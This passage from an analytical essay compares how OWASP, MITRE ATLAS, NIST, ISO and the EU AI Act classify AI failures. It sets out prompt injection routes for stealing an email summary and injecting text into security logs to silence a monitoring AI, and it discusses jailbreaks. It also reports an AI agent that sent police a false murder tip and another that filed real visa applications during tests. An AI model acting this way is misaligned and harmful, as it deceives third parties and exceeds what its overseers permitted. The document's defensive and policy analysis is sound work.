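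OWASP's own diagram of the ten risks, which Eric describes, shows each one's role in an attack. The outer ring contains the ways in, the middle ring the conditions that make an attack worse, and the centre the final impacts. Excessive agency is in the middle ring, but OWASP drew it with a dashed outline because it can also be a way in. Both groupings are valid, but a developer planning defences would probably prefer Eric's, while somebody reconstructing an incident would prefer OWASP's.

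A regulator also needs categories that identify somebody who can carry out a legal duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law from the AI Act, covers products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems...* that the law governs products, not how a customer deploys an agent. If the travel agency bought a sound assistant and gave it too much access, OWASP's category of excessive agency would fit, but the manufacturer might have no vulnerability to report.

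### How OWASP ranked its risks

OWASP based its earlier lists on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition it also collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and the project built automated classifiers to sort them. The community vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

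The project leaders gave the vote more weight than the incident data because the list is a consensus product, and they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter of the weight enough for the incident data to move an entry when it differed greatly from the vote.

OWASP's vote and the incident data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. They differed widely on prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. The largest gap was for misinformation, which Invicti reports was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident data. It rose from ninth to seventh in the top ten.

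An invented example with four risks shows how the weighting works. Each risk has a score out of ten from the vote and another from the incidents. The combined score is 0.75 times the vote score plus 0.25 times the incident score. OWASP may have converted its votes and counts into scores differently, but the effect of the weights is similar.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score, 75/25 | Combined score, 50/50 |
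|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 1 | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| Excessive agency | 7 | 8 | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| Misinformation | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 2 | 4.25 | 3.5 |

Prompt injection stays first despite having the lowest incident score. Misinformation overtakes improper output handling. With these weights, a risk that trails another in the vote can pass it only if its lead in incident score is more than three times its deficit in the vote. Misinformation trails by two points in the vote and leads by seven in incident score, just over the six points it needed.

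With equal weights, excessive agency would come first and prompt injection third. Prompt injection loses first place in this example once incidents get more than 30 per cent of the weight. The real scores may have been less sensitive to the weights, but a reader who sees only the final order can't tell how much it depends on them.

#### Do good defences explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). On this view, the public count understates the risk because companies' defenses already keep the count down.

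This is plausible but needs qualification. Steve Wilson, who founded the list and co-led the 2026 edition, told ReversingLabs that attackers' injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, the models' own resistance probably isn't keeping the count low, but defences around the models could be. For example, if an attacker fools an assistant that can only read public fare tables, there will be little damage to record.

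Reporting bias could produce the same low count. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in identifiable products, so a prompt injection against one company's custom-built assistant may never get an entry. The company may not notice the attack, and if it does, it has good reasons not to disclose it. Many entries also describe flaws that researchers found before anyone suffered a loss, so calling them "incidents" is imprecise.

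Suppose attackers attempt 10,000 injections, defences stop 9,000, and 2 per cent of the 1,000 that succeed reach a public database. The database then lists 20 injections. Suppose models also give 1,000 false answers that cause losses, and 20 per cent of those reach the database. It then lists 200 false answers, ten times as many, although both problems caused the same number of losses. Stronger defences or more secrecy would each reduce the number of injections listed, and readers could not tell from that number alone which had happened.

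The way cases are classified may also matter. If an injection makes an assistant leak customer records, a classifier could file the case under prompt injection, which was the cause, or under sensitive information disclosure, which was the result. Filing cases by result would lower the injection count even if just as many injections succeeded.

OWASP's published totals do not show which explanation is right, but other evidence could. If defences account for most of the gap, companies that spend little on them should suffer many more successful injections than similar companies that spend a lot. If reporting bias accounts for it, confidential records, such as the files of firms that investigate breaches, should contain a much larger share of injections than public databases do. Either way, a low public count would be a poor reason for a company to neglect the problem.

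The same caution applies to misinformation. Public databases of AI harm rely heavily on news reports, and a chatbot's false answer is newsworthy. The victim also usually finds out, as Jake Moffatt did when Air Canada refused the refund. Misinformation may therefore rank high in the incident data partly because it is easy to notice. OWASP discounts the low figure for injection but mostly accepts the high figure for misinformation, and it would be more consistent to question both.

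Another security vendor, Mend.io, argues that voters think mainly about attackers, while the incidents show that the "most expensive failures" have no attacker. The first claim is persuasive, since security specialists spend their careers on attacks. The second goes beyond the reported results, which measure how often failures occur, not what they cost. A thousand wrong answers about refunds could easily cost less than one stolen customer database.

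The voters' and leaders' jobs may also have affected the result. Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both roles in mind when Wilson writes about the list. OWASP announced four new sponsors in September 2026, including the security companies F5 and WitnessAI. A vote among people who sell or operate defences against attackers is likely to favour risks that involve attackers, though this doesn't show that anyone distorted the ranking.

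MITRE, ISO and the EU decided what to include in their frameworks in different ways. MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS on the basis of one documented case, however few people worry about it. An ISO standard needs the support of at least two thirds of the participating national bodies, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, which favours wording that many countries and industries can accept. The European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated the EU's categories, starting from a proposal by the Commission.

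### Political instructions to NIST

NIST is a US government agency and answers to the White House. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. It gave this instruction in a passage about free speech and "American values", and offered no new evidence that these risks had become smaller.

The plan's supporters can argue that a government agency should not encourage companies to decide which political claims are false, or to adopt contested social policies in the name of risk management. Critics can reply that people still lose money, jobs or opportunities because of false or biased outputs, whatever the framework calls them. The 2023 text was also partly political. NIST wrote it because of an act of Congress, and its broad idea of harm reflects judgements about what a society should care about.

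How much the revision changes the framework depends on whether NIST removes only certain words or entire risks. The clearest target is a passage under the *govern* function on prioritising workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when organisations manage AI risks. NIST could delete that passage and still treat discrimination by an AI system as a harm. It could also remove references to climate change but keep those to data centres' use of electricity and water. The revision, which is still under way, also matters for state laws that give companies a defence based on the framework.

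OWASP moved in the opposite direction on misinformation, raising it two places about a year after the Action Plan, but the two documents use the word somewhat differently. The Action Plan's concern is free speech. OWASP means incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. A wrong refund period on an airline's website is misinformation in OWASP's sense, though it has nothing to do with political speech.

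NIST's nearest category for that error is confabulation, in the Generative AI Profile, so NIST could remove every use of the word "misinformation" and still cover this risk. But a compliance officer who searches both documents for "misinformation" would find a prominent entry in one and nothing in the other, and might wrongly conclude that NIST no longer recognised the problem.

In a second political decision, an executive order on 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. NIST (2026) followed the order in its November announcement of the draft attack taxonomy, calling the document a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report and referring to attacks on "Agentic SI Systems".

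Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The federal usage also includes a chatbot that quotes air fares. A reader in Europe could easily think the new taxonomy covered only very advanced systems and ignore it. The 2025 edition of the same NIST series used "AI", so a simple text search would also miss much of the connection between the two editions.

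### Revision at different speeds

MITRE updates ATLAS monthly. OWASP updates its LLM list less often. It published the 2025 edition in November 2024, about 15 months after the first edition and 21 months before the current one. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. NIST planned to formally review its framework by 2028, but the Action Plan then called for an earlier revision.

Legislation usually takes longer still. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before it entered into force. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list in Annex III without a new act, but only in areas already on the list and under set conditions. Companies that must redesign products to comply have some reason to prefer a law that rarely changes.

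These different schedules affected how much each security document covered agents. In January 2026, ATLAS and OWASP's new agentic list contained much more about agents than NIST's attack taxonomy did, partly because NIST did not publish its draft with an index of attacks on agentic systems until that November.

A list of specific risks goes out of date much faster than general guidance, so slow revision hurts it more. NIST's advice to establish what a system is for and whom it could affect applies to agents as well as chatbots. OWASP's 2025 edition treated misinformation mainly as a problem of users trusting fluent answers. By 2026, OWASP also had to consider models whose wrong answers trigger payments, write code or instruct other agents.

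Frequent revision can also make it hard to tell which edition is current and when it was published. Eric checked OWASP's website on 5 and 12 August 2026. Both times, the main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, although the 2026 edition was available elsewhere on the site. The new edition's date was also unclear. Its web page gave 3 August and its cover gave 4 August, but by 12 August the PDF listed the date as still to be decided. This could matter in a dispute over what a company should have known that week, though it won't matter to most readers.

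### Useful specialisation or costly confusion?

The variation extends beyond these five frameworks. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from existing frameworks. In the paper that introduced it, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri, Grundy and colleagues extracted 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into 23 subdomains. The average document covered 34 per cent of the subdomains, or about eight, and the most comprehensive covered about 70 per cent. The broader domain of misinformation appeared in 44 per cent of the documents. The database has since grown to more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

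Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause. They attributed 51 per cent to the AI system's decisions or actions and 34 per cent to humans, with the rest unclear or due to something else. About 37 per cent were intentional and 35 per cent unintentional. Security lists such as ATLAS, which contain only deliberate acts, therefore leave out a large part of what other writers count as AI risk. These percentages are shares of entries and do not measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

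These figures are consistent with either view of the divergence. A privacy paper that covers two of the 23 subdomains may be narrow by design. A single list of all 1,700 risks would be complete or nearly so, but a developer with a week to secure a chatbot could not use it. Separate frameworks also let specialists update their own part without waiting for everyone else to agree.

The publishers' work can also feed into other frameworks. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a separate project from the Top 10, says its guidance shaped ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The 2026 Top 10 has an appendix that maps its ten risks to specific versions of nine other frameworks. On this view, the publishers have divided the work, and a sensible company will use several frameworks together.

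The main objection to having several frameworks is that somebody has to read them all, follow their revisions and work out where they overlap. A bank can employ a team for that, but a start-up with twelve staff may choose one framework and assume that it covers everything. If it chooses ATLAS, it could prepare carefully for attackers and never check whether its chatbot's answers are true. The temptation for larger companies is to choose the framework that makes their product look safest.

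Specialisation is a good defence of the differences that come from writing for different audiences, but it does not justify two meanings of "misinformation", a federal name for AI that almost nobody else uses, or code numbers that refer to different risks in different years. Publishers could reduce that confusion without merging their frameworks by defining their terms and including the edition in every reference.

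## Failures on which the frameworks disagree

The frameworks treat five kinds of failure very differently: prompt injection, jailbreaks, false output that no attacker caused, biased output, and actions that nobody asked an agent to take. Security specialists disagree on whether prompt injection, the best known of the five, is a vulnerability.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

Joseph Thacker finds flaws in AI products and reports them through bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for such reports. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, he argues that around 95 per cent of the time, by his rough estimate, the real flaw is what the application lets the model do once somebody has manipulated it.

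Thacker's example is an assistant that reads a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing instructions for the AI, and the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, which also holds a login code. The attacker could obtain the summary in three ways:

- The assistant puts the summary into the web address of an image, which the user's browser then requests from the attacker's server. The fix is to stop loading such images automatically, or to load them only from trusted sites.
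- The assistant emails the summary to the attacker. The fix is to make the user approve every outgoing message.
- The assistant visits a web address that contains the summary. The safest fix is to take away its web access, though a developer could also limit it to addresses that the user has supplied.

The same kind of message starts all three thefts, but each needs its own fix. Thacker complains that some companies treat reports of such thefts as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, so a company could close one route and leave the others open. Instructing the model to ignore commands in emails helps, but attackers can usually bypass the instruction. In OWASP's terms, the image theft is a case of improper output handling, and the other two are probably excessive agency. Thacker thinks many incidents that people file under OWASP's first risk would fit better under its third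 or tenth.

Thacker accepts that prompt injection is sometimes a vulnerability in its own right. For example, an attacker might write text into security logs that causes the AI system monitoring them to raise no alert about a real break-in. The developer can't fix this by removing a permission, because the system's purpose is to judge the logs. A human could check all the logs, but then there would be little point in using the AI.

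Miessler (2025) disagrees with Thacker and argues in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* that it is one. Miessler compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a search box, for example, and the database runs it as a command. Everyone calls that a vulnerability, Miessler argues, and prompt injection comes from the same confusion of instructions with data. Miessler also compares an AI application to the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. Miessler argues that being close to thousands of strangers is a vulnerability even if the Pope accepts it as part of the job, and that calling it a vulnerability encourages people to look for alternatives, such as a body double for the Pope or, for AI, a design that separates instructions from data.

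The comparison with SQL fits the cause better than the remedy. Programmers can send a database its commands and the user's data separately, which prevents most SQL injection. Miessler concedes that ordinary language has no equivalent separation. He also concedes that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Miessler cites CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, but CWE lists weaknesses, not vulnerabilities. A model's inability to separate instructions from data can be a weakness shared by thousands of products, while an email assistant that sends messages without approval has a vulnerability of its own. What we call a vulnerability could still affect who gets the blame, although neither writer discusses liability. On Thacker's account, the blame would fall on whoever gave the assistant its permissions, usually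 the application's developer or the deployer. Miessler's account makes it easier to blame the company that built the model.

### Prompt injection in CWE and CVE

MITRE maintains both ATLAS, which lists prompt injection as an attack technique, and the CWE list, which has included it as a weakness (CWE-1427) since 2024. The two entries are compatible because an attacker uses the technique to exploit the weakness.

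The Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines the weakness as building prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. The entry falls under command injection, which supports Miessler's comparison. The weakness can arise during application design, model training or system configuration, so the entry does not identify one responsible party.

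The guidance on using the entry is narrower than its title. Under that guidance, a different entry may be needed for a jailbreak, or when the main problem is that the product trusted third-party text it should not have, as can happen in indirect injection. All three of Thacker's examples arrive in a stranger's email, so a strict reader could exclude them from the entry that most people would look up first.

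In early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. Three recent ones have little in common:

- Amazon's record for Kiro Web, a hosted programming tool, describes crafted content that could let an outsider run commands in a customer's development environment. Amazon cited CWE-1427 together with the older entry for operating-system command injection. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and arose only with certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.
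- The record for REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, describes a chat assistant that reveals its system prompt to a logged-in user. It scores 4.3. The only consequence mentioned is that the prompt would help an attacker to write further injections.
- IBM's record for its operating system IBM i describes a way for a logged-in user to gain administrator rights. The description contains nothing about a language model, so the CWE-1427 label is probably a mistake.

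The Kiro record is consistent with both sides of the argument because Amazon listed the injection and the command execution as separate weaknesses. The REMS record is harder to reconcile with Thacker's position because the injection received a number without any further damage. It also does not fit easily with OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover the system prompt. Anyone who counts CWE-1427 records to measure prompt injection would include IBM's flaw and miss indirect injections filed under other entries.

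### What AI companies accept as a flaw

Companies' bug bounty rules are another guide to what counts as a vulnerability. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference of 2026, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) analysed the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists published by the research firm Gartner. The sample includes model developers, makers of generative AI applications and suppliers of AI infrastructure, but not companies that merely put a chatbot on their website, such as Air Canada.

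Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability. Only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies, which is 18 per cent of the sample, or 29 per cent of the 168 vendors that had a channel. Some of these policies exclude AI flaws. Under Tripadvisor's, for example, attacks on its AI systems are ineligible.

The researchers used keyword searches to extract 422 passages about AI from the 48 policies. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 100 passages. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They discussed their differences, and one researcher then coded the rest. The passages contained 140 statements that placed a type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table shows some of the types.

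| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages are shares of a small number of policy statements, not of the 264 vendors in the sample. The ten statements that accept prompt injection would represent less than 4 per cent of those vendors. One more policy that accepted hallucinations would raise the share accepting them from 14 to 25 per cent. In places, the paper's text gives 42 per cent for harmful output and 17 per cent for hallucination, but its counts give 45 and 14.

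A policy that does not mention AI may still cover AI flaws. The policy for Cursor, a programming tool, does not mention them, yet the company has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. The figures therefore show what companies promise in writing and probably understate what they fix.

Companies were most willing to accept an AI flaw when they described it as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as preventing one customer from seeing another's data. This fits Thacker's advice to title a report "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent" and leave out "prompt injection". Eight vendors excluded some AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because testers could not reliably reproduce the result.

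The exclusions do not mean that companies consider AI flaws trivial. Of the 33 bounty programmes that Piao and colleagues found with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host bug bounty programmes for other companies, have added the OWASP list to their categories of vulnerability. A researcher can therefore choose an OWASP category when submitting a report and then learn that the company does not accept that kind of flaw.

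### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safety restrictions, for example by presenting a request for bomb-making instructions as part of a novel. A user typically jailbreaks a model to get the forbidden answer for themselves, whereas an attacker typically uses prompt injection to turn an application against its operator or another user.

According to the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google rejects jailbreak reports partly because it considers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The first reason is sound if the only concern is the security of Google's other customers, but it doesn't address harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a bomb built with instructions from a jailbroken model.

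OWASP's 2025 edition treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS has a separate technique for it. NIST's Generative AI Profile classifies risks more by their result, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for a bomb would fall under dangerous content, and one that produces instructions for a chemical or biological weapon would fall under weapons information. The EU AI Act has no category for jailbreaks, but its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk require adversarial testing, which in practice includes jailbreak attempts.

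Researchers who discover a jailbreak have few places to report it. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to do so. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The companies grade reports by criteria that the researchers cannot see. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so this is an insider's complaint. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a published jailbreak would help the people the restrictions are meant to stop. But it also means that outsiders can't tell which jailbreaks a developer knew about, or when.

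In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The company can pay for a report without calling the problem a vulnerability.

### False and biased output

When an airline's customer-service chatbot invents a refund period, OWASP calls the failure misinformation, NIST calls it confabulation, and ATLAS does not cover it. The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from high-risk systems, but such a chatbot is not normally classed as high-risk.

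Vendors mostly exclude such errors from their bug bounty programmes. Amazon says they may have "no clear application security impact" (quoted by Piao and colleagues), and OpenAI does not consider them standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. The exclusion is reasonable for a bug bounty, because a company that paid for every false statement a model made would receive an almost unlimited number of reports, most of which no engineer could fix with a patch. But it is a poor reason to conclude that the errors are harmless.

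Piao and colleagues also matched vendors in their sample to about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation for 15 per cent. As with the incident data behind OWASP's list, news coverage affects these shares. Even so, bounty programmes rarely reward reports of the kinds of failure the public most often reads about.

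Biased output is even further from the usual idea of a vulnerability. Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications and selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women. Any single rejection looks ordinary, because the tool also rejected 700 men. The bias is visible only when somebody compares the groups, so a security tester who submits one application can't detect it.

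An employer may also have introduced the bias after the developer shipped the tool, by adding its own past hiring decisions or by setting a particular cut-off score. A CVE record identifies a product and its affected versions, which is little help if the same version is fair at one company and discriminatory at another.

NIST and the EU legislature give bias much more attention than the OWASP and ATLAS security lists do. NIST lists control of harmful bias as a trait of trustworthy AI, and the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to examine training data for bias. OWASP has no separate entry for bias, and ATLAS covers it only if an attacker caused it, for example by poisoning the data. A company that relied on these two lists could pass a thorough security review and still have a discriminatory product.

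### An agent's unrequested actions

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders.

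Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give out personal details or send anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe the killer.

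Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, but they still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right about the consequences, but largely because the spam filter caught the tip. A more convincing message might have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

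*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

OWASP's closest category for the police tip is excessive agency, which would apply if the model had more freedom on live websites than the test required. Whether it did is debatable, because the test was to carry out tasks on real pages. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. ATLAS does not cover the tip, because there was no adversary. Under NIST's framework, the wasted police time and the risk to innocent people would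 both count as possible harms. The tip would probably not have been a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act, even if the Act had applied, because no serious harm followed.

A newer US definition fits better. It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a week after Anthropic's report. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

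A cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, whereas a control incident is caused by the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without authorisation. But an unauthorised payment or message, such as the police tip, can be a control incident without breaching anyone's computer security.

The tip still doesn't fit the definition perfectly. Anthropic had asked the model to invent tasks and had not prohibited using forms, so a lawyer could argue that the action was within its instructions. But not lying to the police was probably an implicit policy. The tip also went straight to spam, so it may not have been "significant". If it wasn't, it might count as what the agencies call a near-miss, since a more serious incident was foreseeable.

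If the web page had contained hidden text telling the model to submit a tip, the police could have received the same message. OWASP would classify the event as prompt injection, and ATLAS would cover it. NIST, NSA and CISA would treat the action as instructed, because an adversary had directed it, and so would not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. These classifications depend on who caused the message, which the police could not have known.

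### Attacks and malfunctions at NIST

NIST had already tried to separate these causes at a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", somebody attacks an AI system and compromises its security. In an "AI-induced incident", the use or failure of an AI system causes harm without such a compromise.

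The first category included prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft. The second included misuse, such as using a model to help make a bioweapon, malfunctions such as hallucinations, and sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions. A jailbreak could go in the first category as an adversarial input or in the second as a step towards misuse. Biased output was not among the examples.

The presentation also proposed that NIST update its existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threatened national security or public safety. That priority is understandable for an agency with limited staff, but it means a wrong air fare or an unfair job rejection is unlikely to get much attention.

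NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, Internal Report 8621, in November. It draws on the views of more than 400 participants and keeps the distinction between attacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Unintended actions did not have a separate heading in the May presentation. NIST now plans to revise its incident response guidelines and clarify the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. At present, a deployer that discovers a harmful malfunction may not know whether to call its own security team or the model's developer.

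### How a flaw gets a CVE number, and what happens without one

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities decide which flaws get a number. Most are software suppliers that number flaws in their own products, but some are security firms or government bodies. Under the programme's rules, a weakness in a product essentially qualifies if somebody could exploit it to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems.

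The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for leading AI companies, which can now find flaws in large numbers. A company that finds a flaw must have reproducible evidence and a human check, and must identify the product, the affected versions and the type of weakness. If the supplier is itself a numbering authority, the supplier decides whether to assign a CVE number. Otherwise the AI company contacts the supplier, which can choose another authority. If no authority has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may publish its own. It should not assign a number if the flaw matters only in an unsupported installation or has no meaningful effect on security in practice.

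An email assistant that sends a user's login code to a stranger could pass these tests. A hallucinated refund period would normally fail because nobody exploited anything, and biased output usually fails for the same reason. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would pass. The Philadelphia tip also involved no attacker, and the fault was at least partly in the instructions written for one test, which are not a product that anyone else could patch.

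A failure without a CVE number, such as a chatbot that keeps misquoting the refund policy, has no entry in the public database that security teams search every day. It also falls outside the usual repair deadlines. A 2021 US federal directive, for example, set deadlines for civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited, but it covered only those with CVE numbers. Many commercial contracts set similar deadlines based on a flaw's severity score.

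Without a CVE record, a claimant also lacks a convenient piece of evidence. The record has a date and names the affected versions, so it helps to show that a company could have known about a flaw before the loss occurred. The claimant may instead need earlier complaints, news reports or the company's internal emails, and may not see the emails until after suing. This makes a claim harder to prove but does not defeat it. Jake Moffatt, for example, won his claim against Air Canada without showing that the airline had any earlier warning about its chatbot.

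Incident reports could supply some of the missing evidence. Hoefer argues that a shared factual record will make AI harms easier to deal with. Such a record can include events with no attacker and no patch. But companies write many of these reports themselves, and in its October report Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request. A person harmed by a similar failure elsewhere might struggle to show that the two cases were alike.

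The table shows how four of the frameworks and the CVE programme treat the five kinds of failure. ISO/IEC 42001 has no column because it does not classify individual failures. For all five, it requires the company to assess the risks relevant to its own systems.

| Failure | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | MITRE ATLAS | NIST framework and Generative AI Profile | EU AI Act | CVE number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
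| Prompt injection | First-ranked risk | Technique | Part of information security | Probably covered by Article 15(5) in high-risk systems | Yes, if it exposes a flaw in a particular product |
| Jailbreak | A form of prompt injection in the 2025 edition | Technique | Depends on the result, such as dangerous content | No category, but adversarial testing for models with systemic risk | Uncertain |
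| False output with no attacker | Misinformation | Not covered | Confabulation | Accuracy duty for high-risk systems | Normally no |
| Biased output | No separate entry | Only if an attacker caused it | Harmful bias | Duties for high-risk systems, and possibly a serious incident | Normally no |
| Agent's unrequested action | Excessive agency, if it had more freedom than it needed | Not covered | Any resulting harm counts | Depends on the system's purpose and the harm | Normally no, unless a product flaw allowed it |

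## What is lost when one framework is translated into another

A company that has assessed its AI under one framework rarely wants to start again for the next, so it usually looks for a crosswalk that shows where its existing work fits. This can save a lot of time, but many crosswalks show only that two items are related, and a reader can easily mistake this for equivalence.

### How a crosswalk is made

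*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's method for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents. Specialists first write down who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of item they will compare, in which direction, and how exhaustive the mapping should be. They then choose a set of possible relationships, match a sample of pairs, and ask other specialists to review the sample before doing the rest. They should also record a reason for each match.

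Many published crosswalks don't explain how the items they match are related. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has matched NIST's Generative AI Profile to AI Verify, its own framework for testing AI. IMDA (2025) pairs one NIST action, GV-1.2-001, with two items on transparency and one on data governance. A reader can't tell from the codes alone whether satisfying the three AI Verify items would complete the NIST action or only contribute to it, or whether the items merely cover the same subject.

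A match can have at least four meanings:

| Meaning | Example | What a company can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Same thing | Prompt injection in the OWASP list and in ATLAS | Work on one largely counts for the other |
| Part of | Prompt injection (OWASP) and information security (NIST) | Covering all of information security covers prompt injection, but not the reverse |
| Related to | Misinformation (OWASP) and information integrity (NIST) | Very little, because each includes things that the other does not |
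| Control for | Excessive agency (OWASP) and human oversight (EU AI Act) | The measure may reduce the risk, but may not be enough |

NIST's method makes finer distinctions. A control can be one way of achieving a goal, an essential part of it, or something the company must do beforehand. Two items can also contradict each other.

How two framework items relate may depend on whether specialists compare their wording or their meaning. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks that contain almost the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The items only overlap when judged by wording, but they are equal when judged by meaning, provided that both documents use the two words for the same people.

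Mapping one framework to another by hand is slow. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes an AI Controls Matrix with 243 control objectives, and comparing it with the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 means considering 9,234 pairs. According to the Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, many organisations now have no practical alternative to using language models, which can finish a mapping in minutes and give a plausible reason for every match. But a model may produce different matches on a second run, and there is no authoritative answer to check them against. A company could run the model several times and send the pairs that change to a specialist, but this would miss any errors the model makes every time.

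Publishers often acknowledge the limits of these mappings. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes the matches in its *Metadata Mappings* as a best-effort first version with no official standing. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks submitted by outside organisations, including Microsoft's, which matches the AI Risk Management Framework to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST staff check that a submission represents NIST's own framework accurately, but listing it does not mean that NIST endorses the other document or that either document covers everything in the other. ISO sells its standard, so readers must buy a copy to check Microsoft's matches.

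### Why chained matches can be wrong

Five frameworks make ten possible pairs, and a company may not find a good crosswalk for every pair. Without one from A to C, it may be tempted to match A to B and then B to C.

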